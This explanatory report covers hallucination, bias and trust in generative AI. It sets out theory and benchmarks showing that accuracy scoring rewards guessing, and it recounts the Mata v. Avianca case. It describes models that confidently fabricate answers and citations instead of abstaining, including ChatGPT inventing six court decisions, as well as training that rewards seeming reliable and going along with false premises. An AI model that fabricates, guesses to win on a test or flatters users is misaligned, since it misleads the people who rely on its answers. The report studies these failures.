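# Hallucination, bias and ethical concerns in generative AI for text and images

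## How text and image generators work and what counts as a failure

Generative artificial intelligence (generative AI) is software that produces new text, pictures, sound or video after training on very large collections of existing material. Examples include chatbots such as ChatGPT and image generators such as Midjourney. These systems sometimes state falsehoods with confidence or describe pictures they never received, and they tend to use stereotypes when a request leaves details open. Their use has also led to disputes over consent, credit for the work in the training data, and the effect of machine-made content on people's beliefs.

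### Language models

A language model is a system that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. The pieces, or tokens, are mostly words and parts of words. Fisher (2024), a philosopher at Cardiff University, gives the example of a text that begins "The dog barks at the". The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, with "cat" and "postman" presumably somewhere near the top. A selection step picks one of the likelier tokens, partly at random, and adds it to the text. The calculation then runs again on the longer text, and so on until the answer is complete. The probability that a model gives to a passage of n tokens is therefore a product:

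p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. The formula has no term for whether a sentence is true, but true sentences often get a high probability because the training text contains, for example, "the capital of France is Paris" far more often than the same sentence with any other city.

The probabilities come from a neural network, a program made of layers of simple connected units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections, which are numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how leading models are built and trained. Most use a design called the transformer, in which an "attention" mechanism picks out the parts of the input that matter most for the next step. In pre-training, developers run the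 network over an enormous body of material for weeks or months. At each position, an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that statements in this material are not labeled as true or false.

Pre-training produces a "base model", which does little except continue text. Given a question, it may well respond with more questions, because texts such as exam papers list one question after another. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes two further stages that turn the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on pairs of instructions and good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare alternative answers to the same request, and developers train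 a second model to predict which answer people will prefer. They then adjust the language model so that the second model scores its answers highly.

A more recent addition, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is limited to tasks where software can check the result, such as mathematics and programming. It rewards correct answers directly. Training on human feedback rewards whatever the raters liked, so it favours correct answers only insofar as the raters could recognise them.

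The public uses systems built around one or more models. The *International AI Safety Report* gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which adds a chat interface, web access, content filters and other parts. A system may use retrieval, which means it searches documents and gives the model the results before the model answers. It usually also has a system prompt, a set of instructions from the developer that the model receives before the user's request. A bad answer can come from any of these parts.

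### Image generators and models that take in images

An image generator produces a picture from a written request. Most work by diffusion. During training, software adds varying amounts of random noise to pictures, and a network learns to predict the noise from each noisy picture and its caption. To make a new picture, the system starts from pure noise with no picture underneath, subtracts some of the noise the network predicts, and repeats this many times until a picture gradually appears.

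The caption steers this process. A text encoder turns the user's words into lists of numbers, and the network takes these in at every step. *A Review on Generative AI For Text-To-Image and Image-To-Image Generation* (2025) sets out a common way of strengthening their influence, called classifier-free guidance. One network learns to predict the noise both with the text and without it, and the system combines the two predictions:

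guided prediction = prediction without text + s × (prediction with text − prediction without text)

At s = 0 the request has no effect, and at s = 1 the system uses the prediction made with the text. Developers generally choose a higher value, which exaggerates the text's effect on the prediction. The pictures then match the request more closely but usually vary less.

Newer generators often replace noise prediction with flow matching, in which the network predicts the direction and speed at which to move from noise towards a finished picture. *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) describes the leading models as using flow matching and transformers adapted to diffusion. The change makes little difference for this report. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) finds the same three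 components in both kinds of model: a text encoder, a central network that makes the picture, and a compression stage that lets the central network work on a smaller version of the image.

Each component can affect who appears in the picture. A sentence can mention a doctor without giving the doctor's sex or skin colour, but a realistic picture of a doctor almost always shows both. A request that leaves such an attribute unstated is a neutral prompt, and what the generator tends to show in response is its default. Smith and colleagues explain that if the text encoder associates "doctor" mainly with men, it narrows the result before any drawing starts. The central network may then exaggerate the most common pattern in its training data. Compression may discard details of faces or dress that were rare in that data, and the later stages cannot restore them.

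A vision-language model takes in images as well as text and answers in text. Typically, an image encoder divides the picture into small patches and produces a list of numbers for each. A connecting network converts these lists into the format that the language model uses for tokens. The language model then processes the picture and the question as one sequence and predicts the answer token by token, as it does with text alone. The answer depends on both the image and what the model learned from text. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this can go wrong. Expectations learned from text can override what the picture shows, or the image-processing part can misread the picture.

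Many current image generators also use a language model to expand the user's request before making the picture, a step called prompt rewriting. For example, the language model turns "a doctor at work" into a paragraph about lighting, setting and perhaps the doctor's appearance. This often gives better pictures, and developers can use it to vary the people shown, for instance by adding a randomly chosen gender or ethnicity when a request names only a profession. Someone who has only the request and the picture cannot tell whether a feature came from the image model's training, the rewriting or the developer's instructions for the rewriting.

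### Hallucination

Hallucination is plausible generated content that is false or that the input does not support. Huang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error. A factuality error conflicts with real-world facts, as in their example of a model that credits Thomas Edison with the first practical telephone, which was Alexander Graham Bell's. A faithfulness error conflicts with the material or instructions that the user supplied. In their example, a passage places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, but the model's summary moves it to the "mountain ranges of central Africa". A reader can catch the Nile error by comparing the two texts, but needs outside knowledge to catch the Edison error.

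Faithfulness to a source differs from factual accuracy. A summary that adds a true fact missing from the article is unfaithful but factually right, while one that repeats the article's mistake is faithful but factually wrong. Liu and colleagues recount that researchers in machine translation first used "hallucination" for output unrelated to the sentence being translated, and that researchers on summarisation then used it for claims without support in the source. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) still treated faithfulness as the opposite of hallucination. Once chatbots began answering questions without a source document, the term came to include false statements in general. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) also applies it to images, video and audio.

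In an example from Liu and colleagues, a user supplies the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London", asks where Holmes lives, and is told that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A specialist in summarisation might call this answer a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while a specialist in answering general questions might call it correct. Liu and colleagues propose stating in advance what counts as the truth (the "reference world"), which part of it the model can draw on, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. An output then contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false under those rules. A claim that the rules can neither confirm nor refute counts as unknown, whereas the older usage in summarisation treated any unsupported addition as a hallucination.

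The scheme also fits images, though less neatly. An image that shows four apples when the user asked for three contains a faithfulness error. Whether an image is false about the world depends more on how someone presents it. For example, an image of a battle that never took place misleads people only when someone shares it as a photograph.

A wrong answer also differs from an abstention, where the model declines to answer, for example with "I don't know". According to OpenAI, models so often give wrong answers instead of abstaining because standard training and tests reward guessing.

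### The dispute over the word

"Hallucination" suggests a mind that perceives something absent, but a language model perceives nothing when it writes. Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, argued in 2024 that "bullshit" is the better word, in the sense the philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave it in his 1986 essay *On Bullshit*. Frankfurt's bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true, unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it.

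The three philosophers argue that ChatGPT's output is at least "soft" bullshit, which requires only a lack of concern for truth, whether or not ChatGPT has intentions. If it has none, it does not intend to convey truths. If it does have intentions, they reflect its design, which on their account aims at text that passes for human writing. The philosophers are more tentative about whether the output is also "hard" bullshit, which requires an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to. They add that true and false output come from the same process, so calling the false output "hallucination" wrongly implies that something unusual has happened inside the machine and that better inputs would fix it.

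Fisher accepts much of this but argues that a mindless program may not be a speaker at all, just as wind in the trees does not say "shhh", however much it sounds like it. If so, the program says nothing and has nothing to be indifferent about. She therefore defines "mindless bullshitting" without reference to mental states, as issuing content in response to a factual question without first assessing that content for truth. Plain next-token prediction meets this definition, but a system that checks its draft against outside sources does not, even if those sources are poor.

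Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, rejects the charge altogether. He argues first that Frankfurt's bullshitter has an ulterior motive and that the concept fails without one, since an actor rehearsing a script is indifferent to truth but is not bullshitting. This has limited force against soft bullshit, which Hicks, Humphries and Slater defined as requiring no motive. His second argument, which is much stronger, is that a mechanism can track truth without caring about it. A compass merely responds to a magnetic field, yet it helps people find geographic north. Similarly, the most probable word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" is also the word that makes the sentence true. How well a language model tracks truth depends on its training data and fine-tuning. Routledge's journal article *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (2025) adds that earlier replies, including Fisher's, addressed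 the Glasgow argument only in part or not on its own terms.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater anticipated something like the compass comparison. They accepted that likely sentences are often true, which may make a chatbot more accurate than chance, but replied that good human bullshit also contains some truth. The two sides seem to mean different things by "indifferent". Hicks and colleagues are probably right if it means having no attitude towards truth, though a pocket calculator is indifferent in that sense too. If it means that the output does not depend on what is true, the answer varies between systems and has to come from evidence.

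*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that training on human feedback rewards fluency, helpfulness and tone, "none of which encode truth", so models learn to seem reliable. This is too strong as a general claim, because raters can mark down errors they notice and verifiable rewards depend on correctness by construction. The argument is more convincing for questions whose answers raters cannot easily check. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) proposes a "Bullshit Index" to measure models' indifference to truth. It also counts partial truths and weasel words as bullshit, though these need not be hallucinations. "Hallucination" remains the usual term, and it does little harm as long as it refers to a kind of output and does not imply that models perceive anything.

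### Bias

"Bias" is used even more loosely. Smith and colleagues use it for descriptive measurements and keep "fairness" for the norm for judging those measurements. Even as a descriptive term, "bias" has several meanings. To separate them, suppose a generator receives the prompt "an engineer" a hundred times and portrays the engineer as a man eighty times and as a woman twenty times.

That is only a skew in numbers. If the men in the pictures also hold tools while the women smile and hold clipboards, the pictures contain a stereotype, which is a link between a group and a role, trait or setting that the prompt did not request. The stereotype would remain even if the pictures showed equal numbers of men and women.

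Amplification needs a comparison. The term applies when the output over- or under-represents a group more than some stated reference does. If women make up 30% of the engineers in the training pictures and 20% of engineers at work, the same twenty pictures amplify the imbalance in the training data and match the workforce exactly. Smith and colleagues reserve the term for departures from the training data, but other researchers compare with employment statistics, so a claim of amplification means little until the reference is clear. Fairness raises a similar choice. The twenty pictures fail a standard of equal shares and meet a standard of proportional representation. (Counting is itself tricky, since somebody has to assign a gender to a face that belongs to no one.)

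Pictures and text can also harm a group through how they portray it, by demeaning people, sexualising them or reducing a culture to a caricature. A single picture can do this, and counting outputs will not reveal it. A skew, on the other hand, may be harmless. Few people will mind if "a retired person" nearly always produces somebody with grey hair. Judging harm requires evidence about how audiences respond and an ethical argument about which responses matter. All of these distinctions also apply to text, such as stories in which every nurse is a woman.

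### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's readiness to rely on a system. Trustworthiness is whether the system deserves that reliance for the task at hand. A user who copies a chatbot's reference into a document without checking it trusts the chatbot, regardless of how often its references are wrong. Users can also distrust a system that is trustworthy for the task, as when they discard a correct translation from a system that translates well.

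It is hard for readers to match their trust in generated text to its accuracy. Careful prose from a human author is some evidence of careful research, but a language model writes equally smooth sentences whether it is right or wrong. Huang and colleagues note that such convincing, human-like responses make hallucinations especially difficult to detect. A survey that finds rising trust in chatbots therefore does not show that they have become more accurate, and a warning that lowers trust in an unreliable chatbot may leave its users better off.

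## Why language models guess when they do not know

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, gives a fuller, mathematical version of OpenAI's view that standard training and tests reward guessing. It opens with a test from November 2025, in which the researchers asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT replied "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek offered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong (one right answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain), and none abstained or asked for more context.

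In this explanation, pre-training gives a base model a statistical tendency to produce falsehoods, even if every sentence in the training data is true. Later training can remove much of this tendency. But developers choose and adjust models by their scores on tests that treat "I don't know" as a failure, so a guess can only help the score. Three of its four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in the question, though the proofs and the code for the experiments are public.

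### Recognising a valid statement and producing one

Recognising a wrong answer is usually easier than coming up with the right one. Kalai and colleagues formalise this observation in a theorem that links how often a base model produces errors to how badly it would do at spotting them.

Suppose that a finite set of plausible texts is divided into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors, and that the training data contain only valid texts. The task is to classify texts as valid or as errors. Half of the texts to be classified come from the same distribution as the training data, and the other half are errors picked at random with equal probability. Any language model can serve as a classifier without further training, because it already assigns a probability to every text. A text is classified as valid if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and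 as an error otherwise.

Let c be the share of test items that the model misclassifies in this way, and g the share of errors among the texts it generates. Theorem 1 then states:

g ≥ 2c − |V|/|E| − δ

The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, concerns calibration, or how closely the model's probabilities match actual frequencies. δ is the absolute difference between the total probability the model gives to all texts above the threshold and their total share of the training distribution.

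If a model is asked for one person's birthday, exactly one of 365 dates is right, so |V| is 1 and |E| is 364. A model that has never seen the birthday gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364. The classifier therefore rejects every date, including the right one. The right date makes up half of the test, so c is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The theorem gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model actually names a wrong date 364 times in 365, which is also 99.7%.

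The proof splits the texts at the threshold. Above it, the classifier makes mistakes only by accepting errors. Each of these errors makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test but more than 1/|E| of what the model generates, so the model's rate of generating them is at least twice the classifier's rate of accepting them.

Below the threshold, the mistakes are valid texts that the classifier rejects. Their share of the training data is twice their share of the test, because only half of the test consists of valid texts. The model gives each of them a probability of at most 1/|E|, so their total is at most |V|/|E|. A calibrated model must place about as much total probability below the threshold as the training data do, to within δ, and the rest of that probability must go to errors. Adding the bounds for texts above and below the threshold gives the theorem.

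The argument then depends on δ being small, and there is good reason to expect this for base models. Pre-training minimises a loss that grows when the model gives low probability to real text. If the model put too much total probability above the threshold, scaling those probabilities down slightly would reduce the loss, so training would not yet have reached a minimum. A small δ is a weak form of calibration, like checking whether a weather forecaster's predictions match the frequency of rain at a single cut-off rather than at every level of confidence.

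A model can avoid the bound by giving up calibration. If "I don't know" counts as a valid response in the birthday example, a model that always gives it never states a falsehood. But this model puts all its probability on a response that the training data never contain for that question, so δ rises to 1 and the bound disappears. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a well-aligned assistant to be poorly calibrated in this sense. The theorem covers base models fitted to their training text, not the effects of later training, so it does not prove that chatbots must always hallucinate.

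Theorem 2 generalizes the bound to include prompts. The ratio in the bound compares the largest number of valid responses to any prompt with the smallest number of erroneous responses to any prompt. The bound is informative for dates and names, where wrong answers far outnumber right ones, but nearly uninformative for yes-or-no questions.

### Facts that appear only once

Theorem 1 reduces the problem to classification, where the causes of error are well understood. One cause is that some facts follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling from examples and apply it to new sentences, but if a person is missing from the data, it cannot work out their birthday from other people's.

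For such arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues assume that each question has a single right answer, chosen at random and independently of all the others, and that "I don't know" also counts as valid. They define the singleton rate, s, as the number of questions that appear with an answer exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples, N. With a probability of at least 99%, any training method then yields a model whose error rate satisfies:

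g ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. In the paper's example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of them. The correction terms are small when there is enough data. For dates, 2/|E| is about half a percentage point, and with a billion examples the square-root term is another half point, so the guaranteed minimum is about 19%, less δ.

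Facts a model has seen once help predict its mistakes because they indicate how many facts it has not seen. The errors come from the unseen facts, since the model might well remember those it has seen once. The reasoning comes from an estimator devised by Alan Turing. Suppose a small data set contains ten mentions of birthdays, with five of Einstein's, three of Marie Curie's, and one each from the obituaries of two little-known people. Turing's method takes the share of mentions that are of people who appear only once, here two in ten, as an estimate of the chance that the next mention will concern somebody not yet in the data.

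The same theorem includes an upper bound, showing that an efficient, calibrated method exists with an error rate close to s, so the lower bound could not be much higher. The theory also fits the observation that models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, or national capitals, since every capital appears many times. Kalai and colleagues cite later experiments by Miao and Kearns (2026) that largely confirm the relationship between errors, the singleton rate and calibration.

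This explanation fits references to books and articles less well, as the paper acknowledges. Authors, journals and libraries all mention a publication repeatedly, so the singleton rate should be low, yet invented references have been a prominent kind of hallucination. These errors do not refute the theorem, since a lower bound near zero is compatible with any number of errors, but the theorem does not explain them.

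The paper attributes these cases to a different cause, a model that is badly suited to the task. For example, a trigram model predicts each word from only the two before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", it uses only "out of", so it must assign the same probabilities to "her mind" and "his mind" in both sentences. If the two sentences are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on. Letter-counting errors have a similar source, because language models receive tokens rather than letters. Similarly, a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database built from the same text. That is plausible, but the theory identifies only a type of cause for invented references, and the paper does not estimate how many a modern network should produce.

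### How scoring rewards a guess

A developer could train a base model to abstain more often, and several techniques for reducing hallucination work well, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage their use. Under accuracy scoring, a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else, including an abstention, earns 0. An answer with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, so guessing scores better than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right.

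A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs L points and an abstention scores 0, an answer that is right with probability p is worth on average:

p − (1 − p) × L

On a test that gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for "I don't know", an answer that is 60% likely to be right scores an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2 if errors lose 1 point, and 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 if they lose 3. In general, answering scores better than abstaining only when the probability of being right exceeds L/(1 + L), where L is the number of points lost for an error. This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for 3 and 90% for 9. A test can also raise the threshold by rewarding abstention. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 points and errors earn 0, the threshold is again 75%.

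Examiners have long used negative marking, and the idea is also old in machine learning. Kalai and colleagues propose that the question itself should state the marking rule, which they call an open rubric. They argue that no single penalty suits every use. Inventing the load limit of a lift does much more damage than inventing the meaning of an acronym. If the question states the penalty, the test can measure whether a model answers less often when errors carry a higher penalty, and nobody has to decide how bad each error would be.

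To find out how common the opposite practice is, the researchers examined ten benchmarks from four influential leaderboards. Only one, WildBench, gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even on WildBench, a reply that fails to help the user may get 3 or 4 points out of 10, while a "fair" reply with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6.

Results from two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show the effect on rankings. The older model, o4-mini, answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. When the models were told that only correct answers earned credit, so they should guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and moved ahead, with 21.8% correct against 20.2% for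 o4-mini. Its lower accuracy in the ordinary test therefore came from caution, which the accuracy score did not distinguish from ignorance.

### A consistency check under different scoring rules

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested whether a change of scoring would make a known remedy, the consistency check, more attractive. They used four models and all the SimpleQA questions. In this check, the model answers a question twice, independently, and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, the system gives the first answer, and if they do not, it abstains. The check relies on a model's tendency to repeat an answer it has learned well but vary its guesses. It cannot catch an error that the model makes every time.

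The table gives the average score per question without the check and then with it.

| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Rule stated, errors cost 0 | Rule stated, errors cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

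Under ordinary scoring, the check lowered accuracy for all four models, even though it removed many errors. For GPT-5, the published scores imply that wrong answers fell from about 44% of questions to about 14%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have seen a seven-point loss and might have dropped the check. Once the question stated the rule, the check raised every model's score, and it also did so at penalties of 3 and 9.

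However, the results combine two changes, penalising errors and stating the scoring rule in the question. The penalty alone was enough to favour the check. When errors lost 1 point but the question did not mention this, the check raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28 and improved the other three models' scores. Without a penalty, the check helped only when the question stated the rule, but in that case the researchers used a different procedure. Because the question told the model never to abstain, the second step picked the better of the two answers instead of withholding both. The small gains in the middle column therefore show that a second attempt helps a little, but they do not measure the effect of abstaining.

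Stating the rule had an effect even without the check. With a 1-point penalty for errors, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 when the question mentioned the penalty. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46 when the instructions told it to guess. Models can evidently adjust to a stated rule, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, worse than a program that always printed "I don't know."

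### AA-Omniscience

A test by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, already penalizes wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. The questions have short, exact answers that usually only a specialist would know. Models get no search tools and are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

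A second model grades each reply. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the expected answer is 24.8 million Btu per ton. The grader marks "24.8" as correct, "25" as partially correct, "28.0" as incorrect, and a statement of uncertainty as not attempted. The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so each incorrect answer carries a penalty of 1. In November 2025, the best of 36 models, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and only two others scored above zero, so a model that refused every question would have come fourth.

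The company also publishes a "hallucination rate":

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The denominator leaves out the questions the model answered correctly. The rate therefore describes what a model does when it lacks the right answer, and it is much higher than the share of all answers that are wrong. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. If a model with this rate gets 60 of 100 questions right, it gives wrong answers to about 24 of the remaining 40 (59%) and abstains on the other 16, assuming none are partially correct.

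Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (late October 2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for its Gemini 4 Argon. These results come from version 1.1 of the test, which has 3,000 questions and leaves out many that had become too easy. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and Argon 48%.

A model with a high hallucination rate can still make few errors, so a low rate alone does not make a model the best choice. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and a main score of 67. The difference implies about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions. Those 12 are more than half of the 21 questions it misses, so its hallucination rate is above 50%. Claude Opus 5.5 has a similar rate but gives about 17 wrong answers per 100. As a model learns more, the questions it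 still misses change, and its rate can stay high while its errors become rarer.

The formula for expected scores helps in choosing between these models. The next table uses the published figures to estimate the number of right and wrong answers per 100 questions, then applies larger penalties. The results are rough because the published percentages are rounded, and a model might answer differently if the question stated the penalty.

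| Model | Right | Wrong | Score if errors cost 1 | Score if errors cost 3 | Score if errors cost 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 67 | 43 | −29 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 48 | 13 | about −90 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 54 | 44 | 16 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 46 | 42 | 29 |

Fable 5.2 is clearly ahead when a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains. At a penalty of 3, it is roughly level with the two Gemini models. At 9, the most cautious model, Argon, scores highest despite answering the fewest questions correctly. No ranking of these models holds for every use, much as Kalai and colleagues argue.

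Comparing rates from different versions of the test can mislead. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a rate of 15% for Argon on the older questions, almost four times its later figure, while GPT-6 Astra's rate barely changed between versions, from 51% to 50%. Rates also vary with a model's settings, and Carbon's was 11% at high reasoning effort but 4% at medium effort. The claim that "Gemini 4 guesses in 4% of cases" therefore applies only to one model, at one setting, on one collection of difficult questions.

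GPT-6.2 Astra often gives wrong answers even when its instructions favour admitting ignorance. This fits the suggestion that accuracy tests leave models permanently in "exam mode", but it also fits simple overconfidence. A model that thought its wrong answers were 80% likely to be right would still give them if each wrong answer lost one point. AA-Omniscience cannot distinguish between these explanations because it does not collect the models' probability estimates. The instructions also do not specify the size of the penalty, so a model could follow them and still answer when its confidence is fairly low.

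The spread from 4% to 59% is more informative, because Google, Anthropic and OpenAI compete on many of the same public leaderboards. Shared incentives cannot explain why their models behave so differently when they lack an answer, so the difference must come largely from choices about training and design. Still, the spread supports the paper's claim that frequent guessing is avoidable. The rate for OpenAI's own models on the original questions also fell, from 81% for GPT-5 in November 2025 to 51% for GPT-6 Astra less than a year later.

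At least one prominent ranking now rewards abstention. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* weights accuracy on AA-Omniscience at 10% of the company's overall index and avoidance of hallucination at 5%. Kalai and colleagues recommend a similar approach, in which the main scores that developers care about are changed instead of adding separate hallucination tests that they can ignore.

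### What happens inside the model

The theorems hold for any source of probabilities, regardless of how it works internally. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain a network's output from its internal activity, have looked for the mechanism that makes a model answer or abstain.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied Google's small Gemma 2 models with sparse autoencoders, a tool that breaks a network's activity into separate patterns, or features. Some features became active when a prompt named an athlete, film, city or song that the model could recall facts about, and others became active for unfamiliar names. Strengthening the "unfamiliar" features while the model was running made the chat version refuse questions about things it knew, and strengthening the "familiar" ones made it invent details about things that did not exist. The features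 came from the base model, so fine-tuning had apparently connected an existing familiarity signal to refusal.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces a similar mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features that lead to "I can't answer" are active by default when a user asks a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but abstains when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented person. When the researchers activated the "familiar" features, the model named a sport for Batkin too.

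The mechanism fails when the model recognizes a name but cannot recall the requested fact. Lindsey and colleagues asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and the model named a famous paper by other people. They propose that Karpathy's name suppressed the model's tendency to abstain, although it could not recall a title of his. This may help explain the references that the theory of rare facts does not. A well-known author or journal could trigger an answer because it appears so often in the training data. The evidence is limited because the researchers studied an approximation of the model, and they reported that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

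Familiarity also does not fully explain hallucination. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer was wrong. In some cases the activity pointed to the right answer while the model kept producing a wrong one, so missing knowledge does not explain every hallucination. The classifiers worked well on questions like those used to train them but much less well on other tasks, which is evidence against a single internal signal for truth that developers could read off.

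Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *H-Neurons* that fewer than one in a thousand of a model's neurons were enough to predict hallucinations. Amplifying these neurons made models more likely to accept false premises and follow misleading instructions. The same neurons already predicted hallucinations in the base models, which fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that the problem begins in pretraining. The link with compliance suggests that a general tendency to give users what they ask for is also a cause, one that the theorems leave out.

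### Whether users would accept more abstention

Better scoring may not be enough if users prefer an answer to an admission of ignorance. Wei Xing, a researcher at the University of Sheffield, made this objection in *The Conversation* in September 2025, responding to an earlier version of the paper. He argued that people would soon abandon ChatGPT if it replied "I don't know" to even 30% of their questions. He added that estimating uncertainty takes extra computation, which is hard to justify for a cheap consumer service but worthwhile where errors are expensive, as in medicine or managing infrastructure.

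Xing's 30% is only an illustration, and he had no experimental evidence that chatbot users would leave. There is better evidence for the underlying preference. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found that the human ratings developers use for fine-tuning are biased against answers that express uncertainty. Such ratings feed directly into reinforcement learning from human feedback, so this pressure would remain even if every leaderboard penalised errors.

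The objection is weaker for everyday use, because tests such as SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience consist of difficult questions. A model that abstains on half of them might rarely need to abstain when people ask for recipes or help with a letter. An assistant can also search for the answer, ask what the user means, or give the part it is confident about. Kalai and colleagues concede that sorting responses into correct, incorrect and abstaining ignores these options, as well as hedges that people commonly use, such as "I would guess".

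They also concede that real users seldom state a penalty. Someone who asks about the dose of a medicine does not add that a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model trained on open rubrics might learn to follow the stated rule but still respond poorly when there is none. The developer could set a threshold in the system prompt, but a general chatbot receives questions about both acronyms and medicines, so it would have to judge the stakes from each question. Tests could measure that skill by applying suitable penalties without showing them to the model, but the test designers would again have to decide how harmful each error is.

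The paper's largest gap is in its evidence about cause and effect. Its experiment shows that accuracy scoring would make a useful check look bad, but not that developers have rejected such checks for this reason, or that different scoring would produce different models. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, came closer to a direct test. They trained models by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a hallucination. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, this reduced hallucinations by 28.9% across four sets of factual questions. The result supports the view that rewards shape guessing, and points to a remedy in training, which developers control whatever public leaderboards measure.

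## Invented citations in court filings

Invented references are easiest to study in court filings, because opponents look up the earlier decisions that lawyers cite and judges often publish accounts of what went wrong.

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023, Avianca asked a federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the claim because Mata had missed the two-year deadline under the Montreal Convention, an international treaty on air travel. One of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline. The judge, P. Kevin Castel (2023), recounts in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* that the research service at Schwartz's firm had only limited access to federal cases, so Schwartz turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used before and assumed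 was a kind of search engine.

The lawyer first told ChatGPT to argue that bankruptcy paused the deadline. It gave a general discussion and the conclusion he wanted but cited no cases. He then entered requests such as "provide case law", "show me specific holdings" and "show me more cases", and ChatGPT produced six decisions that do not exist. He worded these requests as if supporting cases existed, and a model whose training rewards guessing was unlikely to reply that it knew of none.

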